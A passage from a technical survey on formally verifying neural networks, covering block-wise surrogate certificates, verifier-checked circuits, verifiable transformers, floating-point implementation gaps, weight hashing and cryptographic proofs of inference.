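Andric applied BlockCert to GPT-2 small and two larger models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B. For the first block of GPT-2 small, the average error was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Andric then replaced all 22 blocks of TinyLlama and compared perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Both versions had a perplexity of about 253.1618, with a difference of 0.00006.

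Each surrogate has the same architecture and weights as its block, so the match is less impressive than it looks. The errors come only from small numerical differences between two ways of running the same calculation. Proving a theorem about such a surrogate is as hard as proving one about the original block. BlockCert provides a format for reporting translations, but nobody has yet used it for surrogates simpler than the blocks they replace.

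The measurements also cover very little text. Those for TinyLlama come from ten prompts totalling 251 tokens. A block passes if its error is at most 0.01 on 94% of the tokens and the model's predictions hardly change, so its error on the remaining tokens may be much larger. Andric says these certificates are empirical summaries, not proofs. Adding more prompts would be of limited help. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) studies how many examples it takes to rule out every other function that a given transformer architecture could compute. For one idealised kind of transformer, allowing a single extra attention head can raise this number from polynomial to exponential, because the extra head can change the output on inputs that the examples miss.

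The theorem's other condition, the Lipschitz constants, is an assumption. The upper bounds Andric could calculate for five of TinyLlama's blocks range from 160,000 to 600,000. Together, the bounds for the last four of these blocks would allow the first one's error of 0.002 to grow by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. The real amplification is much smaller. When Andric altered block 15, a change of up to 4.26 grew to at most 42.23 by the end of the model, which is a factor of ten over six blocks, or about 1.5 per block.

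Even so, the assumption that every constant is 1 seems to be wrong. The largest error listed for the five blocks is 0.041. If the other blocks were no worse and no block amplified errors, the total could not exceed 22 × 0.041, or about 0.9, but the measured difference reached 2.13. Part of the gap may arise because the listed errors are too low, since the "worst-case" errors for blocks 5 and 15 match figures that the paper elsewhere gives as averages. Either way, the theorem does not yet give a useful bound for TinyLlama.

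### Circuits that a verifier has checked

To test a circuit, researchers run the model with the circuit's components intact and everything else *ablated*, meaning fixed to an uninformative value such as zero or an average. If the model still performs the task, they conclude that the circuit is responsible for it. They usually run this test on a sample of inputs.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit is ε-equivalent to the full network throughout a region of inputs, rather than testing it on a sample. They do this by running the two side by side in a verifier. To find the circuit, they start from the whole network and remove components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove ε-equivalence.

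| Network's task | Components | Circuit size, sampling → proof | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 → 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 → 19.2 | 47% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 → 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| Steering an aircraft on a runway | 8 filters | 5.8 → 6.8 | 10% | 3 minutes |

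Most of the circuits found by sampling failed on some input very close to the images used to find them. The circuits found with proofs hold by construction and are only slightly larger, so in these networks an exact guarantee requires a lot of computing time but few extra components.

Hadad and colleagues also address a weakness of ablation. A component may never take the value zero in normal use, and a circuit that works with zeros may fail with realistic values. Their second guarantee requires the circuit to give the right output for any values of the excluded components that some input in the region could produce. Only 33–63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages met this requirement.

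A search that removes one component at a time can stop too early. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output, so the search keeps all three, although the last term alone is enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and that their two guarantees together ensure this property under certain technical conditions. Under the same conditions, they can also find a minimum size for any faithful circuit. If removing a set of components leaves an unfaithful circuit, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of that set, so no faithful circuit can be smaller than the smallest collection of components that includes a member of every such set.

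These guarantees are narrow. Each circuit in the table covers only three images of one class, or three similar runway images, and small changes to them. For the classifiers, the verifier compares only the score of the correct class. The largest network has fewer than 300,000 weights, and none is a transformer. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that they know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real transformers. They train and test their own circuit finder on artificial transformers whose circuits are known in advance.

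### Verifiable Transformers

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, gets further with transformers by making the tasks very narrow and changing the model where necessary. In the main task, the model reads code containing an open quotation mark and has to close it with a single or a double quote. Only the choice between the two tokens counts, so this is agreement on a decision, the relation g(N(x)) = g(M(x)). Somani defines four properties, each for a stated set of inputs:

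| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program on every input |
| Invariance | Changes that are irrelevant to the task never alter the choice |
| Edge necessity | Deleting any one connection in the circuit alters the choice on at least one input |
| Robustness | No small change to the final contents of the residual stream alters the choice |

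#### Verifying a circuit directly

The most straightforward method is to give the circuit itself to an SMT solver. Somani trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters on the quote task and a similar task with square and curly brackets. The model uses *sparsemax*, a piecewise-linear substitute for softmax. Each task has 128 possible inputs. The solver verified all four properties for a quote circuit with three connections and a bracket circuit with six.

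Running all 128 inputs would have established equivalence, but robustness required the solver because it covers infinitely many small changes. When Somani retrained the model with the same settings, the robustness check returned "unknown" for half of the inputs, because small changes could push the normalisation step from one linear piece to another. Models without normalisation didn't have this problem.

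#### Verifying through a surrogate

If a circuit is too complicated for the solver, Somani trains a small ReLU network to imitate it and then searches for a short program that matches the ReLU network. The solver compares the program with the ReLU network, and a separate check compares the ReLU network with the circuit. Both comparisons require identical decisions, so if they succeed on every input in the domain, the program makes the same decisions as the circuit and no error accumulates between steps.

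Somani tried this on two circuits from earlier research. For bracket counting, the solver proved that the program and the imitation agree on the whole domain. For quotes, the program matched every example used to fit it, but the solver found a three-token input on which the circuit outputs a single quote and the program outputs a double one. This method leaves the original circuit unchanged, but the proof is about the imitation, so it applies to the original only if the second comparison is exhaustive.

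#### Looking for circuits at the scale of GPT-2

Somani then trained a model the size of GPT-2 small, with sparsemax and a piecewise linear activation function. He fine-tuned it until a fixed constant could replace the division in each of its 25 normalisation steps. Huang and colleagues could only assume this substitution in their decompiler, but in Somani's model it is exact. The change raised the model's loss, the error measure used in training, by only 0.0087.

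Somani searched this model for small circuits in three rounds, each time testing the result on new prompts:

| Round | New prompts | Quote circuit correct on | Bracket circuit correct on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 512 | 511 (17 connections) | 512 (340 connections, all 144 attention heads) |

The bracket circuit from round A was perfect on the prompts used to select it, but the search found an exact bracket circuit only in round C, when it kept every attention head in the model. Both tasks need the same simple algorithm, which is to find the opening symbol and copy its type, so the difference must lie in how training spread that algorithm over the model. The search may have missed a smaller exact bracket circuit, particularly since the last round favoured wide margins over small circuit size.

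#### Replacing attention heads with programs

After these searches, Somani decided to build a circuit that could be verified. The domain was the 1,280 quote prompts from round C. Somani replaced two attention heads with short programs that use the tokens and their positions to determine where each head attends. This removes the products of unknown quantities that solvers can't handle. Somani then retrained the whole model to repair the damage caused by the replacement.

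The model recovered but no longer used the programs. Deleting both left its choices unchanged. The same thing had happened in the 8,000-parameter model. An audit found that the large model had a backup route from the start. With both original heads deleted and no retraining, it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. Retraining extended this route to the other 24. A proof about the installed programs would have been valid but would have described a mechanism the model didn't need.

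To fix this, Somani froze every parameter outside the programs' heads, recorded their hashes, and trained only parameters whose effect disappears when the programs are deleted. The model without the programs is then identical before and after training, so training can't have created a new way around them, though the old backup route remains and its extent is known.

One of the two heads was unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections, from the token embedding to the first feed-forward network, from there to the head with the program, and from that head to the output. All four properties hold on all 1,280 prompts. Checking them took 67 seconds, whereas an earlier encoding took about eight minutes to build for a single prompt. The new check is fast because it requires no search. Once the prompt is fixed, the program's choice of positions is fixed too, and exact arithmetic determines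 which piece of each activation function applies.

The robustness check is a short calculation. If r is the final vector in the residual stream, the score of token t is uₜ·r + bₜ, where uₜ and bₜ come from the weights. Suppose the correct token y leads the other token t by a margin m, and each entry of r can change by up to ε. The lead can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of u_y and uₜ, so the choice is safe if

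m > ε‖u_y − uₜ‖₁.

Somani required this for ε = 0.01. The prompt with the least room to spare would have allowed 0.015.

The proof covers the circuit with everything else in the model deleted. In the full model, other components, including the backup route, also affect the output. Somani ran the full model on the 1,280 prompts and it chose correctly every time, but this establishes its behavior only on those prompts. The verified model is also an altered version of the original, with slightly worse perplexity (25.6 compared with 24.7). Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". That is acceptable if the user can deploy the altered model, much as Tegmark and Omohundro expect proved code to run in place of the network, but it is little help to someone who needs a guarantee about an existing model.

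### Do large networks have short faithful programs?

The quote and bracket results support different answers to whether a large trained network has a short faithful program. If it has none, no learned translator can find one, however capable it is.

#### The case from modular structure

Optimists believe trained networks consist of simple parts with separate functions, and that these parts are hard to see because training packs many of them into the same weights. If so, a network trained without this packing should be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, up to 999 in every 1,000. Across 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss.

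One of the circuits closes quotation marks with nine connections. One neuron detects quotes, another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, and an attention head finds the quote and copies its type. Somani's three-connection circuit has broadly the same structure. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues inferred that long lists would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, and they also caused them in ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a high accuracy score, because the researchers used it to predict errors that nobody had seen.

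Progress has also been fast. *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, an essay by a researcher who worked on the sparse models, notes that a well-known circuit from 2022 needed over two dozen whole attention heads to explain one simple behaviour. The sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, where a channel is a small part of a head. The essay acknowledges that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible.

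Most of this evidence comes from networks that researchers trained to be readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a large fraction of weights can be explained in sparse models but not in ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues have preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that convert each model's internal values into the other's. But they describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and haven't been able to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

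*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) may be the optimists' best evidence for ordinary language models. Hayes and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python programs that predict each attention head's attention pattern. The overlap between predicted and real attention was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, so the heads of larger models were easier to describe. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by 16% or more, depending on the model. However, the easiest heads were replaced first, and in TinyLlama, deleting those heads did no more harm than replacing them, up to about a quarter of all heads. The programs also describe only where a head attends, not what it copies from there, and they leave out the feed-forward networks.

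#### The case from diffuse computation

Sceptics reply that a short program captures the tidy part of what a network does and misses the rest, which is spread thinly over many components. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this on a much-studied task in which the model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" and has to continue with "Anna". Four circuits for GPT-2 small made the same choice as the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it gets wrong.

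The circuits describe how to do the task, which differs slightly from what the model does. A translator makes the same error when it writes down the familiar program. Averaging hides this error because the model rarely makes mistakes on this task (225 in 26,000 prompts in one test set). Zhang and colleagues also considered whether the mistakes are close calls that any small difference would flip. When they compared mistakes with equally close correct answers, the gap shrank for some other tasks but remained for this one.

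They then put omitted attention heads back into one circuit at particular positions in the sentence. Adding 63 of 3,574 candidates raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14% to 75%, and lowered its agreement with the model on correct answers by less than half a percentage point. This result supports both sides, because the errors come from identifiable parts of the model rather than random noise, but the circuit had to grow a great deal and still missed a quarter of them.

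In larger models, researchers often replace feed-forward networks with *transcoders*, trained substitutes whose units are easier to interpret. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that its transcoders leave 15–20% of the variance unexplained. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical error is about 40% as large as the variation in the signal. Errors of that size in each block would make the composition bound useless, even if every Lipschitz constant were 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that part of the unexplained variance is systematic. Some methods match the original model exactly on a given prompt, but only by adding "error nodes" for whatever the interpretable units miss. The explained part can also be unwieldy, as in one circuit for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that has 347 nodes and 8,923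 connections.

A commenter on the optimists' essay argues that being certain of the answer to even one question about a model requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. This requirement matters especially for proofs. The commenter once hoped that good approximate arguments could get around it, but became less optimistic because of *self-repair*, in which other components compensate for one that is removed, and because of heads that work against the model's own answer. Somani's backup route looks like a case of self-repair.

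#### How much the program has to contain

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* points out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and doubts that anyone could explain them briefly enough for a person to grasp. A counting argument makes part of this objection precise. There are fewer than 2ᵇ programs shorter than b bits, while a million unrelated yes-or-no facts have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of answers. For almost all of these combinations, a program that gives every answer correctly therefore needs about a million bits. So a model that has memorised a great many unrelated facts has no short faithful program on a domain that includes questions about them.

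The argument doesn't apply to a narrow domain, or to a decision that depends on few of those facts. A long program may also be good enough for a proof if most of it is a table of facts and the theorem holds whatever the table contains. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to sceptics more generally that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists aren't put off studying those. That is a good reason to keep trying, though it doesn't imply that a short program will be found.

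Researchers can also design a transformer from the start so that the trained network can be converted into a Python program. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained these networks, called Transformer Programs, on nine small tasks. In the best baseline runs, the models got every sampled test right for sorting and for counting how often each number appears, but they got the complete answer right on only 16% of tests for ranking numbers by frequency and 3% for addition. Better training data raised addition to 76%. Midway through one addition run, the network was right on 90.5% of problems, but the program extracted from it at that point was right on only 14.2%, because some of what the network had learned was lost when continuous values became discrete choices.

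Readable code wasn't always correct either. One counting program with a perfect test score failed on a list of seven 4s. It counted all seven but output six, because no training example had needed the answer "seven" and so the program had no label for it. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks. All five were then correct on all 335,922 possible inputs. Checking every input was possible only because the lists have at most seven items and use six symbols.

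The dispute has a definite answer for any particular network and domain. A small circuit proved to agree with the network throughout the domain would settle it in the optimists' favour, while a lower bound of the kind Hadad and colleagues calculate could show that the sceptics are right, at least about circuits made from the network's own components. Nobody has yet produced either for an unmodified language model on a domain too large to enumerate.

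## From the checked network to the network that runs

Suppose someone has proved that an extracted program is ε-equivalent to a network's stored weights throughout the domain. The proof treats the network as a function of exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function. A user who sees only the outputs also can't tell whether the deployed network uses the weights in the proof or different ones.

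### Rounding and the order of additions

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, like a number in scientific notation. Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but just above that only every second one. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ should give 16,777,217, which single precision can't store, so the computer rounds the result back to 2²⁴. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits and has room for the sum. As a result,

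2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0 in single precision, but 1 in double precision.

The order of operations matters too. In single precision, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1, because no step needs rounding.

One unit of a network may add up thousands of products, often in no fixed order. Cordeiro and colleagues call the mismatch between the network that a verifier analyses and the one that runs the *implementation gap*, and they list several causes. Parallel processors can add numbers in a different order on each run. Some software picks an algorithm to suit the workload, and on graphics processors it may switch between four ways of computing a convolution, the basic operation of many image networks. Other software merges layers to save time, and standard mathematical libraries differ in how they round functions such as the exponential.

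The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which option wins when two are nearly tied. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that when a language model picks one different token, every later token can change too.

### The deployed verification problem

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, state precisely what a verifier would have to prove about a running network. Let f(x; θ) be the network in exact arithmetic with weights θ, arranged so that a non-negative output means the requirement holds. Existing verifiers try to prove that

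f(x; θ) ≥ 0 for every x in D.

Let E be the deployment environment, which includes the number format, the hardware, the software and the order of operations. The same input may give different outputs on different runs, so let r(x; θ, E) be the set of all outputs that can occur. The deployed problem is to prove that

z ≥ 0 for every x in D that E can represent, and every z in r(x; θ, E).

For a translation, the condition on z becomes |z − M(x)| ≤ ε, where M is the extracted program.

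A proof about a network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the network that runs. Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the final interval is certain to contain the exact result. Suppose such a verifier bounds the sum of 2²⁴, −2²⁴ and 1 in that order. No step needs rounding, so the interval contains only the exact answer, 1. If the deployed network uses 32-bit floating point and adds the 1 before subtracting, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴ and the output is 0, outside the interval. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because it would still be bounding the exact sum.

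Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds can fail like this in any environment that uses standard floating-point numbers and allows every order of addition. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find the worst case, and the researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard. All eight verifiers they tested accepted networks whose deployed behaviour differed from what the verifier had analysed.

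Interval bounds cover the deployed network's output if the environment is deterministic and the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules. Szász and colleagues expect any practical solution to need strong assumptions of this kind.

### Four ways to deal with rounding

#### Verifying the code

The most direct approach is to verify the program that runs, with its floating-point numbers. General software verifiers can reason about such programs. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight verifiers on 912 problems about neural network code in C.

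One of the simpler problems concerns the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls when x rises. In single precision, it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for an x that is 0.000003 larger. A proof that relies on the function never falling would not hold for the code.

On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems and an incorrect one on 3%. In every category that used whole networks, they solved less than 10% of the problems, and the largest network had only 170,000 parameters. The tool with the most correct verdicts, 371, also gave 121 incorrect ones. Progress has been uneven. ESBMC, one of the more reliable tools, solved 162 problems in its 2024 version, 231 in its 2025 version (with ten errors), and 114 in its 2026 version.

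#### Bounding the rounding error

Another approach is to keep the proof about exact arithmetic and add a bound on how far the deployed network's results can differ from the exact ones. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) does this for the requirement that small changes to an input never change its class.

The method starts from a classical result about rounding. Each operation has a relative error of at most u, which is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. If a unit adds up n products w₁z₁, …, wₙzₙ, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

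γₙ(|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|), where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1,

apart from a minute extra term for numbers very close to zero. This bound holds for every order of addition, so nobody needs to know the order. For 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, the absolute values add up to about 33.6 million and γ₃ is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, so the bound is about 6. The exact sum is 1, and the bound therefore covers the computed values 0 and 1.

Murray carries the error forward through the network. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most a known factor and adds some rounding error of its own, much as errors accumulate from block to block in BlockCert. Let m be the computed lead of the top class over another class, R the largest change to the input, and L the fastest rate at which the exact lead can change. The method certifies the input if, for every other class,

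m > L·R + E₁ + E₂.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every input within R. Both are needed because L applies only to the exact network. We use E₁ to get from the computed lead to the exact lead at the original input, and E₂ to get from the exact lead back to the computed one at the changed input.

Certifying an input takes a few milliseconds. Allowing for rounding lowered the share of test images that were both certified and correctly classified. The share fell from 95.40% to 95.17% for handwritten digits, and from 35.95% to 16.96% for small photographs from CIFAR-10. Running the network in double precision before deployment, to measure the actual errors, raised the CIFAR-10 share to 27.52%.

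Murray also searched for false certificates from an earlier certifier that ignores rounding in the network. On ordinary trained networks, the search found none among the test images at the usual size of change. On networks whose weights Murray had altered as an attacker might, it refuted up to 7.9% of the certificates. Rounding therefore matters most when the supplier of the weights might be hostile. The new method rejected every certificate that the search had refuted.

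The same kind of bound would extend a proof of agreement to the deployed network. If the deployed outputs are within ρ of the exact ones, and the exact ones are within ε of the program's, the deployed outputs are within ε + ρ of the program's. The program's margin must then exceed 2(ε + ρ). In the earlier collision-avoidance example, where the margin is 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the proof still holds for the deployed network if ρ is below 0.05.

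This approach isn't yet usable for large language models. Murray's method covers only simple layered networks, and it excludes merged operations and specialised chips. It also certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, because the error bounds become too large. Language models usually run with 16 bits or fewer.

#### Using whole numbers

Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum is too large to store. A network that runs entirely on integers can therefore give the same output for a given input on every machine. Floating-point addition is also independent of order when all the values are whole numbers of moderate size, so someone who designs a network for this purpose can avoid rounding in floating point too.

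Converting a trained network to integers, a form of *quantisation*, changes the function it computes. Solberg's Sable defines an integer version of a transformer in which the input determines every rounding step, including those in normalisation and softmax. For Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with about 32 billion parameters, the integer version and the usual 16-bit version give the highest probability to the same next token at 86.3% of positions, and the integer version's perplexity is 8.3% higher. For two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. So an integer version can be about as useful as the original but still differ from it too often for a theorem about one to apply to the other.

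The theorem should then be about the integer network from the start. Cordeiro and colleagues note that this requires different solvers, because most neural network verifiers are built for real numbers. Existing work on integer networks uses integer programming or solvers that reason about individual bits.

#### Accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) leaves the arithmetic as it is and checks individual runs. It accepts a result if each operation's output is within a set tolerance of what another computer gets. A provider runs the model and publishes a record of the result. Anyone with the weights can repeat the run and challenge the result within a fixed period. In a dispute, the provider divides the computation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose outputs differ by too much. They repeat this until a single operation remains. For models with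 1,000 to 5,000 operations, dividing in two each time takes 11 to 13 rounds. The challenger's total work is 0.39 to 1.24 times that of running the model once.

If nobody objects, the only overhead for the provider comes from fixed settings that slow the model Qwen3-8B by about 0.3%. Setting the tolerances is harder, because guaranteed worst-case bounds proved too loose. A simulated attacker who could change every operation's output within those bounds altered the answer of the language model BERT-large in up to 59% of attempts. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each model on 50 inputs and several types of graphics processor, and set the tolerances at three times the largest differences they saw. For transformers, the measured differences are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds, and no attack succeeded against the tolerances based on these measurements.

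However, a proof can't treat tolerances measured on 50 inputs as guaranteed. TAO can show that a particular run was close to what the published weights should produce, but the theorem requires the same closeness on every input in the domain. New hardware or software may also require new measurements, since an untampered run could otherwise exceed the old tolerances.

### Which network is the certificate about?

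A file of weights is only a list of numbers without a specification of what to do with them. Many tools exchange networks in a format called ONNX, which does not formally define its operations. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation for convolution says only that the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Other entries refer the reader to the software libraries that the format is supposed to be independent of. In early 2025, a working group was in the early stages of defining a version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

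Manino and colleagues converted ONNX networks into C. For 2 of 208 problems with known violations, none of the inputs that violated the requirement in the original network did so in the C version. The C code has an exact meaning, but it is one of several possible interpretations of the ONNX file.

A certificate therefore needs an exact definition of every operation, such as TorchLean's in Lean, and the program that reads the network file must follow it. That makes the program part of the trusted base. Otherwise, an exporter that swaps two inputs or drops a setting could leave the certificate describing a different network from the one that runs.

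#### What a hash adds

A cryptographic *hash* is a short number calculated from a file. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing any bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash. If a certificate contains the hash of the weights file, anyone with that file can check that the certificate refers to it.

The hash has to cover more than the weights, because the same weights give a different function if the software reads them in another number format or connects the layers differently. TAO hashes each matrix together with its shape and number format, and hashes the list of operations separately. It then combines the hashes in pairs, and those results in pairs again, until one remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets someone prove that a particular matrix belongs to the model without sending the rest of the model. A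 language model's output also depends on its hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens, so *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) includes both in the published identifier.

None of this shows which file is in use. A provider can publish the hash of a certified model and answer requests with a cheaper one.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

Running a trained network on an input is called *inference*. A proof of inference shows that particular weights produced a particular output from a particular input. The provider first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short value that plays the same role as the hash. It then runs the model and expresses the computation as equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so checking the equations at random points will almost certainly expose a false one. The checker can do this without having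 the weights or repeating the computation. Under standard assumptions about hash functions, Solberg puts the chance of a false proof passing at about 1 in 10³¹.

The arithmetic has to match here too. Sable's equations use remainders after division by a prime slightly larger than two billion, so an equation could hold for the remainders but not for the integers themselves. That would let a provider alter the computation. Solberg rules this out by proving that no quantity in the equations becomes large enough for this to happen.

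#### Current costs

For one request of 4,096 tokens to Qwen2.5-32B, Sable produces a proof in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Across the models tested, this is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, and proposed a much faster method that checks only a sample of the computation:

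| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time for the provider | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | Whole computation | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | Whole computation | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sampling method | Llama-2-7B | A sample | 0.006 s | 3.4 MB | 0.012 s |

Anthropic's FlashProve handles a larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400 billion parameters, only 16 billion of which are used for each token. According to Solberg, it processes about 111 tokens a second on one processor, and each proof is about 19 MB. By default, a proof confirms only the one token that follows a stretch of 1,024 tokens. Song says proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to read the same text. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps proofs under 4 kB for each part of a layer, but takes about 6.3 seconds for each feed-forward part,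 even in networks no wider than GPT-2 small.

At these speeds, a proof can support a later audit but can't be ready before a car has to steer. Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the weights, while FlashProve hides them, so Solberg recommends Sable's proofs only for models whose weights are public.

#### Proofs about the model in service

Sable and FlashProve prove statements about an integer version of the model. Song objects that providers usually serve the floating-point version, which can give a different answer when two tokens are nearly tied. An honest provider may then be unable to prove the answer it gave. FlashProve-Next instead records the ordinary floating-point run and checks randomly chosen pieces of it against rounding tolerances.

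The odds follow the same formula as for random test inputs. If half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss it is 0.5¹⁰⁵, or about 2 in 10³², so even a provider who tries repeatedly has almost no chance of passing. But the default settings tolerate any error that affects just under half of the computation. If only one part in 10,000 is wrong, 105 checks will miss it about 99% of the time. Such checks are therefore good at detecting the substitution of a cheaper model, but not a change to a single decision. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

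#### Combining a proof of inference with a certificate

Suppose F is the integer network with a given commitment. A certificate shows that |F(x) − M(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D, and a proof of inference shows that the provider's output y equals F(x). If x is in D, then

|y − M(x)| ≤ ε.

This works only if both proofs use the same commitment and the same definition of F. A certificate for the floating-point weights and a proof about their integer version would not combine.

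A user who has x, y and the program can check this inequality directly, without either proof. Having both proofs is more useful when a requirement involves outputs nobody has requested. A rejected loan applicant may want to know that the decision would have been the same for an applicant of the other sex. A certificate can establish this for the network as a whole, and the proof of inference shows that this network made the decision. But a proof of inference alone does not show that the answer is correct or safe, because one can be produced for a harmful output too.

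### When the model changes

Any change to the weights changes the hash, so a certificate for the old file does not refer to the new one. The certified claim may still be true of the new network, but somebody has to prove it again.

Bollig's second network shows how much a modest change can matter. With both inputs between 1 and 10, its output is within 0.063 of the larger input. If we round all its weights and constants to one decimal place, the network becomes

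N′(x) = 0.2·ReLU(0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.8·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.1x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1.

On this domain, N′ differs from the larger input by 0.02x₁ + 0.08x₂ − 0.1, which reaches 0.9 when both inputs are 10. The old claim of agreement is now false by a wide margin, but the output still never exceeds 10.1, or even 9.82. A new proof about the weights could establish this directly, whereas ε-equivalence with ε = 0.9 would show only that the output is at most 10.9.

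If a change is small, comparing the new network with the old one, using VeryDiff or a similar tool, may be easier than starting again. The difference between the two networks is then added to ε. Murray notes that such tools assume exact arithmetic for both networks, so the rounding error ρ must also be added.

Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, is less predictable because it is usually meant to change behaviour, but it may sometimes leave part of a certificate intact. Suppose the certificate has a separate statement for each layer, as described earlier, and fine-tuning changes only the last two layers. The statements about the other layers are still true because they depend only on those layers' weights. A Merkle tree shows which layers have changed, and only those need new proofs. If the changed layers no longer satisfy the old statements, the program has to change too.

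The opposite problem arises when the file stays the same but the hardware or software running it changes. A new driver, chip or software library doesn't change the hash of the weights, but it may change the order of additions, the precision or how operations are merged. Murray's bound would still hold under a new order of additions, but not after a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. A certificate should therefore also name the number format and the kinds of operation it allows, so that an operator can tell whether it still applies after an update.

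## Safety arguments that do not need a faithful translation

Some safety arguments don't require a proof that a program agrees with a network, which takes a lot of work and which nobody has managed for large networks. People can use the translator's account only as a guide to a proof about the original weights, or run the extracted program and discard the network. If they know the rule a network should follow, they can also have a model write the weights from that rule, so nobody has to interpret a trained network. In each case, a mistake by the AI can still cause problems, but it can't make the proved statement false.

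### Using the account to guide a proof about the weights

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with a different random seed, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no feed-forward network. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

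The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number one smaller, and copies whatever it attends to. In the list 12, 40, 7, 31, the number 40 gets tens of thousands of times as much attention as 31, so the model outputs 40.

The most obvious way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million), without using the mechanism. This takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy. For lists of 20 numbers, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. A *compact proof* uses the mechanism to cover many inputs at once.

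#### Covering many lists with a few

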